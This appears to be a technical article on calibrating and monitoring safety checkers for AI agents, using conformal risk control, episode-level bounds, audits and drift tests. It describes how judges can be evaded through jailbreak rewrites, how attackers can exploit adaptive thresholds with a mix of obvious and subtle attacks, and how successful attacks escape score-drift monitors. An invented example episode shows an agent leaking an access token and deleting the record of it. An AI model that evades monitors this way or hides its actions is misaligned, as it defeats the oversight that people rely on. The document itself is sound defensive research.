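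If we don't know how much the two checkers' misses overlap, their combined miss rate can be anything from zero to the lower of their individual rates, which is 5% here. If each checker flags 10% of safe actions, the pair raises false alarms on between 10% and 20% of them. Ray derives these limits for any number of judges.

Language models used as judges are likely to share weaknesses because they learn from similar text. In a small test, Ray tried 12 rewrites of each of 34 attack instructions that the judges normally flag. The most effective rewrites raised the miss rate by 45 percentage points for one judge and 64 for a larger one. When either judge could block, the increase was still 41 points, so the second judge helped very little. Ray warns that these results can't be generalized to other pairs of judges because of how the instructions and rewrites were selected.

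The developer can avoid assuming that the two checks are independent by calibrating them as one checker. If both scores are on a similar scale, she uses the higher of the two as the combined score and applies the usual rank rule to it. The bound then holds however much the two checks' misses overlap. Showing a miss rate of at most 0.25% at 95% confidence would still take 1,197 unsafe cases without a joint miss. If she has 300 and the pair misses none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1% at the same confidence.

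If instead an action is blocked only when both checkers flag it, as in a pipeline where the second checker runs only on actions the first one flags, the combined miss rate can be as high as the sum of the two rates. For two checkers with 5% miss rates, that is 10%.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

The developer can also count each episode as one case, however many actions it contains. The guarantee then requires whole episodes to be exchangeable with future ones, but the actions within an episode may depend on one another in any way, as the proof in *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) makes explicit.

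She first has to decide what counts as a miss. Take this episode, with invented scores.

| Step | Action | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the project settings | safe | 0.10 |
| 2 | Open the credentials file | safe | 0.35 |
| 3 | Copy an access token into a public log | unsafe | 0.22 |
| 4 | Delete the record of the copy | unsafe | 0.15 |
| 5 | Rebuild the test server | safe | 0.60 |

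If it is enough to flag the episode at some point, only the highest score, 0.60, matters. Any threshold up to that value raises an alarm, although a threshold of 0.60 does so only after the token has leaked. A late alarm may still be useful for an audit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that in AI control, which studies how to use untrusted models safely, a trusted monitor selects actions or whole runs to audit.

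If the software ends the episode at the first flag and the aim is to prevent harm, the developer should use the highest score up to and including the first unsafe action. Here that is 0.35, because a flag at step 2 would have stopped the agent in time.

If the software blocks single actions and lets the agent continue, it has to flag every unsafe action, so the number is the lowest score among the unsafe actions, 0.15. Ray proves a bound for this version.

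Whichever definition she chooses, each unsafe episode has one score, and the rank rule applies unchanged. A 5% average guarantee requires at least 19 unsafe episodes of any length, compared with at least 399 unsafe actions under the union bound for 20 steps. But she needs complete episodes, with labels detailed enough for her chosen definition.

Ray's episode bound counts all episodes, including safe ones. If only 4% of episodes contain an unsafe action, a checker that never flags anything meets a 5% limit, so calibrating on unsafe episodes alone is better here too.

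Feedback from the checker also affects the three definitions differently. If the software ends the episode at the first flag, the checker doesn't change anything before that flag, so the developer can calibrate on logs recorded without one. A user who restarts the task begins a new episode, and the developer has to decide whether restarts are part of her population. If the agent continues after a block, those logs don't show what it would have done next, so the developer has to rerun episodes at each candidate threshold. A lower threshold could even produce more harm by leading the agent to take different actions, so she should test the thresholds with Learn then Test instead of relying on the rank rule.

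False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If the checker flags each safe action independently with probability 2%, it will flag at least one action in 64% of safe episodes with 50 actions. Under the first definition, a brief attack is easier to miss than a long one because long episodes have more chances to produce a high score. A developer who worries about brief attacks can calibrate short episodes as a separate group.

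Combining risk estimates for the individual steps doesn't work well as a substitute for episode labels. *ToolChain-CRC* uses the formula 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, whose value always lies between the highest single risk and the sum of the risks. For 20 steps at 5% each, that range runs from 5% to 100%, and the formula gives 64%. This estimate of the true risk is right only if the steps are independent, but the developer can still use it as an episode's score and calibrate it.

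The other substitute is to track how often the software asks a person for help. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) bounds the chance that at least one step's prediction set leaves out the true label. It warns that nobody can observe this rate in deployment, because the true labels are missing, and that the share of runs sent to a person is a different quantity. That share can omit runs in which a checker confidently passes a harmful action, because the checker doesn't ask for help.

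### A monitor that watches a run as it unfolds

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested the first definition on language-model outputs. Their monitor scores the output after every step and raises an alarm as soon as a score crosses a fixed threshold. (Low scores are suspicious in their paper, so the directions are reversed here.) They set the threshold with conformal risk control for an average guarantee, or with a Hoeffding-Bentkus bound for a confidence guarantee.

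In their main experiments, they controlled the share of safe outputs that raise an alarm, so these results carry no guarantee about misses. They used three kinds of data:

| Data | What counts as unsafe | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A wrong final answer | A model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning |
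| Anthropic's red-team conversations | A successful attack, as rated in the dataset | Llama Guard, reading the conversation so far |
| FineHarm, single exchanges with a chatbot | Harmful output | A small model trained on FineHarm to detect harm word by word |

They compared their monitor with e-valuator, published by Sadhuka and colleagues in 2025. After each step, e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm limit. If the ratio is exact, Ville's inequality keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm within α, however long the run, but e-valuator has to estimate the ratio with a separate classifier for each step. The 1/α level can also be stricter than necessary for runs of limited length. To catch more failures, a second version sets the alarm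 level from held-out successful runs.

The simple monitor was competitive with the other methods. Every method kept false alarms within the limit except the first version of e-valuator, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. On the red-team conversations, the second version of e-valuator caught the most attacks. On FineHarm, the fixed threshold caught the most harmful outputs.

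The fixed threshold also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong mathematical solutions. Schirmer and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they average each method's delay only over the failures it catches. A method that also catches harder failures near the end therefore gets a worse average. A fairer comparison would use only the failures that all methods catch, or count a missed failure as the longest possible delay.

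The source of the score mattered more than the statistical method. Using Llama Guard's scores never caught more than 80% of the successful attacks, while the detector trained on FineHarm caught nearly all the harmful outputs in that dataset. With a false-alarm limit of 30%, the specialised judge caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers in mathematics. Using Mistral's confidence in its own words, which requires no extra computation, caught about 50%.

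In a separate experiment, Schirmer and colleagues reversed the guarantee to limit the share of unsafe outputs that never raise an alarm. They calibrated only on the wrong solutions, which amounts to applying the rank rule to each solution's highest score. They left out e-valuator because it can limit only false alarms. The miss rate stayed within the target for both language models. At strict targets, the false-alarm rate was high, and it was higher for Claude than for Mistral.

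They link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions (90%, against 26% for Mistral). But that share can't directly affect the false-alarm rate, because it is calculated only among correct solutions. Claude's wrong solutions may look more like correct ones, and there were probably fewer of them to calibrate on.

This experiment used only mathematics problems, where an "unsafe" run is one with a wrong answer. It supports the method's arithmetic, but the study included no test of the miss guarantee on harmful conversations. An alarm counts as a success even at the last step, so the bound doesn't limit how much of an unsafe output the user sees before the alarm.

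### Regenerating text until it passes

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) builds retries into the system itself. While a language model writes, a guardrail model checks each completed claim, roughly a sentence. If the guardrail flags a claim, the software deletes it and lets the language model try again. If the language model gets stuck, the software randomly disturbs the model's internal state to produce something different.

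The paper proves three results. The first uses the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound to give an upper confidence limit on the average risk of finished outputs at fixed settings. The printed statement seems to cover each individual output, but the proof only supports a limit on the average. The second applies Learn then Test to choose among settings. These two results treat each finished output as one case, so they include the effect of all the retries.

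The third result is false. It states that deleting and rewriting claims gives the same distribution of outputs as discarding every output the guardrail rejects, assuming that the guardrail rejects any output containing a part it would reject. Suppose that a model begins with claim A or claim B, equally often, and that the guardrail accepts both. The next claim always passes after A but passes only 10% of the time after B. If the software discards whole outputs, about 9% of those that survive begin with B. If it rewrites only the second claim until it passes, half of them do. The distributions differ because discarding whole outputs removes most of those that begin with B, while rewriting the second claim keeps them.

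Kang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models with adversarial prompts. The measured risk stayed below the certified limits and was the lowest of the six methods they compared. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results, while generating ten answers and picking the safest took over 40 seconds.

However, "risk" in both the theorems and the experiments means the probability of harm according to the guardrail. The same model selects which claims to rewrite and scores the result, so any harm it can't detect counts as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of this outside classifier.

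Retries make the dependence worse. Suppose a jailbroken model writes an unsafe claim 90% of the time, and the guardrail misses 5% of unsafe claims and flags 10% of safe ones. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of producing an unsafe claim that passes and a 9% chance of producing a safe one that passes. The software retries until a claim passes, so a third of the accepted claims are unsafe, despite the 5% miss rate. If reviewers labelled a sample of finished outputs and the developer used those labels as the loss, the first theorem would bound actual harm, including the effect of retries.

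## Checking the promised miss rate before and after deployment

Before release, the developer or an auditor can check the promised miss rate on unsafe actions that nobody has used for training, tuning or calibration. After release, the agent, its users and its attackers may all change, so someone has to keep measuring the miss rate.

### Testing the claim on fresh cases

Suppose an auditor collects 100 fresh unsafe actions and the checker misses six at t = 0.26. That is above the 5% target, but it doesn't refute a guarantee about the average miss rate. The calibration set and the test set both vary by chance, and the number of misses follows a beta-binomial distribution that accounts for this. With the threshold at the fifth-lowest of 99 calibration scores and no ties, six or more misses in 100 happen 38% of the time even when the guarantee holds.

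An auditor can ask whether the calibration went wrong, or whether this particular threshold misses more than 5% of unsafe actions. The table shows how many misses in 100 unsafe actions would be evidence of each. The first percentage is the chance of such a result if the calibration is sound, and the second is the chance if the true miss rate is exactly 5%.

| Guarantee | Threshold | Expected misses | Evidence of a faulty calibration | Evidence of a miss rate above 5% |
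|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average | 0.26 | 5 | 12 or more (3.4%) | 10 or more (2.8%) |
| 5% with 95% confidence | 0.12 | 2 | 7 or more (3.3%) | 10 or more (2.8%) |

Ten misses at t = 0.26 show that the threshold is too high. The guarantee may still be true, because it holds on average over calibration sets and an unlucky set can produce a bad threshold. Seven misses at t = 0.12 are compatible with a true miss rate of 5%, but a sound calibration would seldom produce so many. The likely causes are a coding error, near-duplicates among the calibration cases, or test cases from a different population.

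An organisation with 20 separately calibrated checkers can test the average guarantee more precisely. If each checker has its own 99 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the average of the 20 observed miss rates should exceed about 6.2% only one time in 20.

Passing a test of this size is weak evidence that the promised miss rate holds. The checker can miss at most one of the 100 fresh cases if those cases alone are to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 5%. A threshold with a true miss rate of 2% would stay within that one-miss limit only 40% of the time.

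Repeated random splits of one dataset can reveal errors in the code, but not whether the data are representative. If the developer randomly splits 199 unsafe actions into 99 for calibration and 100 for testing 1,000 times, the average miss rate should be within about 0.2 percentage points of 5%. An off-by-one error in the rank would move the average to 4% or 6%, but it would still be about 5% if all 199 actions came from the wrong agent. A better test of the data is to calibrate on one month's actions and test on the next month's.

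### A frozen threshold on new tasks

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a 2026 study by Xueping Gao, tests how well frozen thresholds perform on new cases. Its monitors read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Gao set every threshold using only calibration data. For AgentDojo and a set of browser tasks, Gao also fixed the whole procedure before testing, but for the other two settings, high-stakes messages and refusals, Gao already knew earlier benchmark results. The thresholds limit false alarms rather than misses, but they come from the same rank rule with the classes swapped.

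In the AgentDojo experiment, a case is one user task with one planted instruction, which the agent attempts ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any of its safe attempts. To limit false alarms to 10% of cases with 95% confidence, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest score among 100 calibration cases. On 75 cases from other user tasks, the activation monitor raised false alarms on 14, or 18.7%. A monitor that also used the visible text raised them on 15, or 20%.

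If calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, the beta-binomial calculation gives a 0.17% chance of 14 or more false alarms. Gao reports six such thresholds for the main activation monitors, but the chance of a result this unlikely at one or more of them is still only about 1%. The calculation treats the cases as independent, however. If several cases share a user task and get similar scores, a count this high is more likely than calculated.

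The other three settings turned out differently:

- **High-stakes messages.** The activation monitor's false-alarm rates were 1% and 2%, against limits of 5% and 10%.
- **Predicting refusals.** The rates were 1.8% and 8.7%, again within the limits. Some test requests also occurred in the training data, but the rates stayed within the limits without them.
- **Browser tasks.** Only 23 independent safe cases were available for calibration, and the two limits need at least 59 and 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao does not count the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

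Staying within the false-alarm limit didn't make a monitor useful. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, the activation monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another version ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time but caught none of the 38.

The results also depend on the unit. When Gao used one attempt per case and recalibrated the threshold, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% limit fell from 20% to 11.8%. Gao ran this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive.

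### Why misses are hard to see in use

After release, nobody labels most of the actions that the checker passes. A user may notice a deleted branch, but an access token copied to a public log can go unnoticed for months, so incident reports give only a minimum count of misses.

If the checker stops the agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether the folder mattered, but a reviewer can still judge whether the deletion would have broken the rules. The developer needs such judgements about blocked actions because the miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of all unsafe actions, including those the checker caught.

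The unsafe actions that the classifier catches are easy to count. In the earlier example, 1% of actions are unsafe, and the classifier misses 5% of the unsafe actions and flags 10% of the safe ones. About one in 11 flagged actions is then unsafe, compared with only one in 1,783 passed actions.

### Auditing the passed actions

Suppose the agent proposes 200,000 actions. At those rates, the checker passes 178,300 of them, including 100 misses. To find ten misses on average, reviewers have to label a random tenth of the passed actions, or 17,830. At one label a minute, that takes one person more than seven weeks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least ten, they need about 28,000 labels.

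Ten misses still give only a rough estimate. They are compatible with a total of roughly 48 to 184 misses, or a miss rate between about 2.5% and 8.8%. An audit of this size could reveal that the miss rate has tripled, but it couldn't confirm that the rate is within the 5% limit.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on actions that score just below the threshold. For example, if the highest-scoring tenth of the passed actions contains 80 of the 100 misses, reviewers could label 40% of that tenth and one in 15 of the rest.

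| Audit of 17,830 passed actions | Misses found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total (true total 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 30 |
| Weighted by score | 33 | 20 |

Finding ten misses now takes about 5,300 labels. To estimate the total, the reviewers weight each miss by one over its chance of selection, so a miss found near the threshold counts as 2.5 and one found elsewhere counts as 15. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses the same correction to train classifiers and identifies variance as its biggest challenge. Variance is a problem here too, because one audit in four would find none of the 20 low-scoring misses.

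Reviewers must give every action the checker passed some chance of being selected for review. If they skip the lowest-scoring actions to save work, they will never find the encoded commands that the checker can't read, and weighting the sample can't correct for those misses.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) turns this kind of sampling into a confidence guarantee and mentions cut-offs for language-model safety classifiers as a use. The software starts by flagging everything. As labels arrive, it raises the threshold whenever the weighted evidence supports doing so, and with high probability every threshold it uses meets the limit. The method assumes independent cases from one unchanging distribution. The limit applies to the average loss over all cases, so with an ordinary loss it would bound the share of all actions that are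 harmful and missed. The developer would have to redefine the loss to bound the miss rate, which is measured among harmful actions only.

### Watching the miss rate over time

A team that runs a test on fresh data every week, each with a 5% chance of a false conclusion, has a 93% chance of at least one false conclusion in a year. Repeatedly testing the same dataset as it grows also raises the chance of a false conclusion. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound designed to fail 10% of the time. When the bound was rechecked as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had failed at some point soon rose above 10%. With a bound based on betting, that share stayed within 10%.

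Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, turn round the betting test described earlier, so that the gambler gains when the error rate is above its limit. For misses, each labelled unsafe action multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(z − α),

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The bet λ may depend only on earlier results. The team raises an alarm if the money reaches 20. As before, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however often they look, provided that the chance of a miss never exceeds α, given what came before.

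With α = 5% and λ = 2.1, each miss roughly triples the money and each catch reduces it by about 10.5%. Three misses among the first five unsafe actions are enough for an alarm. If the true miss rate is 15% from the start, an alarm takes between 43 and 58 unsafe actions on average. These actions must be a fair sample of all unsafe actions, caught and missed. If reviewers find them by labelling random proposals, 1% of which are unsafe, they need 4,300 to 5,800 labels on average.

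A long period with few misses can delay the alarm when the miss rate later rises. If the checker misses 2% of the first 500 unsafe actions, the test's betting money shrinks so much that detecting a later jump to 15% would take more than 600 further unsafe actions with the same bet. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. The guarantee then becomes that false alarms are at least 1/δ steps apart on average, so δ has to be small. With δ = 0.1%, the average is at least 1,000 labelled cases.

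The main test by Podkopaev and Ramdas compares the average error since deployment with the error measured beforehand, plus a tolerance so that harmless changes don't raise an alarm. In one experiment, they used the method of Bates and colleagues to calibrate an image classifier's prediction sets to an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, and then added fog to the pictures. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm. An average since deployment can also stay low after a recent rise in errors. If the checker misses 2% of 900 unsafe actions and then 20% of the next 100, its average miss rate is still 3.8%.

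*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) avoids this by limiting the estimate to a recent window. It labels a uniformly random sample from the window and computes an upper bound on the current error rate that remains valid as more labels arrive.

All of these tests need true labels, though Podkopaev and Ramdas allow them to arrive late or in batches. Timans and colleagues limit false alarms for each threshold separately, so a developer who monitors 20 thresholds and keeps switching to one that still looks good needs a further correction.

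### Detecting drift without labels

Monitoring only a classifier's scores avoids the expense of labeling. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared each classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The four classifiers were a fine-tuned DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

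Leong inserted five kinds of changed prompts, including paraphrases, jailbreaks and prompts with adversarial suffixes, into streams of harmless ones. All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and an unchanged control stream raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

These figures provide little information about misses. The reference prompts were harmless and the inserted prompts were mostly harmful, so the monitor mainly detected that harmful prompts had started to arrive. In a simulation with DeBERTa, about 20% of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected the change 80% of the time. If only 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, all of those unsafe actions could change without setting off such an alarm.

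The most dangerous change is also the hardest to detect this way. Leong took 22 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa into giving harmful prompts low scores and streamed them back to it. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because the successful attacks looked like harmless traffic. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with those of a second classifier worked better. Of 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa passed, this comparison flagged 37 when the second classifier was Llama Guard and 46 when it was Text-Moderation. A reviewer could use these disagreements to choose which passed actions to audit.

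Harmless variety in the prompts can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts from several sources, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixture.

Leong also tried to repair the calibration automatically after an alarm, using weighted conformal prediction. This method gives an old calibration case more weight if similar inputs have become more common. It estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The table shows how often the prediction set contained the true label for paraphrased prompts, with a target of 90%. The last two columns are calculated from Leong's reported differences.

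| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. These models represent each text by 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only 300 calibration cases, so the simple classifier could separate old cases from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old case the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as not reweighting, and the software reported no error. With reweighting, DeBERTa recovered most of its loss on paraphrases but gained only two points on prompts with adversarial suffixes.

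Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma, but Leong measured this only on jailbreak prompts.

All 300 calibration cases were harmless, and all the changed prompts counted as harmful. Because the calibration never covered harmful prompts, the drop after the change is not a fair measure of how drift affects a miss bound. The collapse of the weights doesn't depend on this flaw and is reason enough not to let software recalibrate a checker without fresh labels.

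### Thresholds that keep adjusting

Online conformal methods adjust the threshold after every labelled case, not only after an alarm. One example is rolling risk control, a 2023 method that Timans and colleagues compare with their own. For a checker with scores between 0 and 1, a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the rule would lower the threshold t by 0.0475 after each miss and raise it by 0.0025 after each unsafe action caught.

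If the threshold t starts at 0.26, this rule misses at most 56 of the next 1,000 unsafe actions. Each miss beyond the 5% allowance lowers t by a net 0.05, and once t reaches zero, the checker flags everything. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, so it doesn't require exchangeability or independence.

But this limits only the long-run average, and the next case may be much more likely to get through. Suppose an attacker repeatedly sends 19 obvious attacks that score 0.90, followed by a subtle one that scores 0.10. Each time, the 19 catches raise t from 0.26 to 0.3075, the checker misses the subtle attack, and t returns to 0.26. The miss rate is exactly 5%, but every subtle attack succeeds. A split conformal bound applies to the next case, averaged over calibration sets, but only if that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

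The rule also needs a label for every unsafe action, including those that the checker passed. Some methods work with less feedback. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, cite work that learns only whether the prediction set was right, or sees the label only when it was. They go further and assume that the system never learns the outcome of its own decisions. For each input, it either decides or asks for the label:

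1. With a small fixed probability, it asks for the label and makes no decision.
2. Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those that would have done well on the labelled inputs so far.
3. After each label, it updates its estimate for every threshold, weighting the result by one over the chance of asking.

The method needs labels for about a T^(−1/3) share of T inputs, which is 10% of 1,000 inputs or 1% of a million. The expected share of inputs with a correct prediction set falls short of the chosen level by an amount of the same order. With 100 candidate thresholds, the theorem implies a shortfall of at most 5.3 percentage points over a million inputs. One of those points comes from counting the labelled inputs as failures.

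That guarantee is too weak for rare harms. It covers safe and unsafe inputs together, so if 1% of inputs are unsafe, the checker could miss all of them and stay within the allowance. It also assumes that an adversary chooses the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a prompt after seeing a refusal. Skalse and colleagues tested the method on adversarially rewritten safety prompts and report that they could control coverage, but those tests don't extend the theorem to attackers who react.

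### When to recalibrate

A single miss is no reason to recalibrate, because a 5% limit allows for misses. The developer should decide in advance which events are.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the checker, its prompt or its preprocessing | Score the calibration cases again and recalibrate before release, provided that nobody used those cases to develop the new version |
| A new agent model, tool or permission | Collect unsafe actions from the new agent and recalibrate |
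| A new group of customers or a new language | Test the threshold on that group's unsafe actions, and recalibrate if they differ |
| A new definition of "unsafe" | Relabel every calibration case, including the safe ones |
| An incident of a kind missing from the calibration set | Search for similar passed actions and estimate how common they are |
| Signs that attackers are adapting to refusals | Red-team the current checker and calibrate on whole episodes that include retries |
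| An alarm from score drift | Label a random sample of recent actions before changing anything |
| An audit or sequential test that shows a miss rate above the limit | Lower the threshold or ask users to approve actions, then recalibrate on fresh cases |

Lowering the threshold is a safe first step when the checker judges each action separately, because it can't increase the misses on a given set of actions. Raising it again requires a new calibration. Each calibration has up to a δ chance of producing a threshold whose miss rate is above the limit, so with four calibrations a year at δ = 5%, the chance of this happening at least once is up to 20%.
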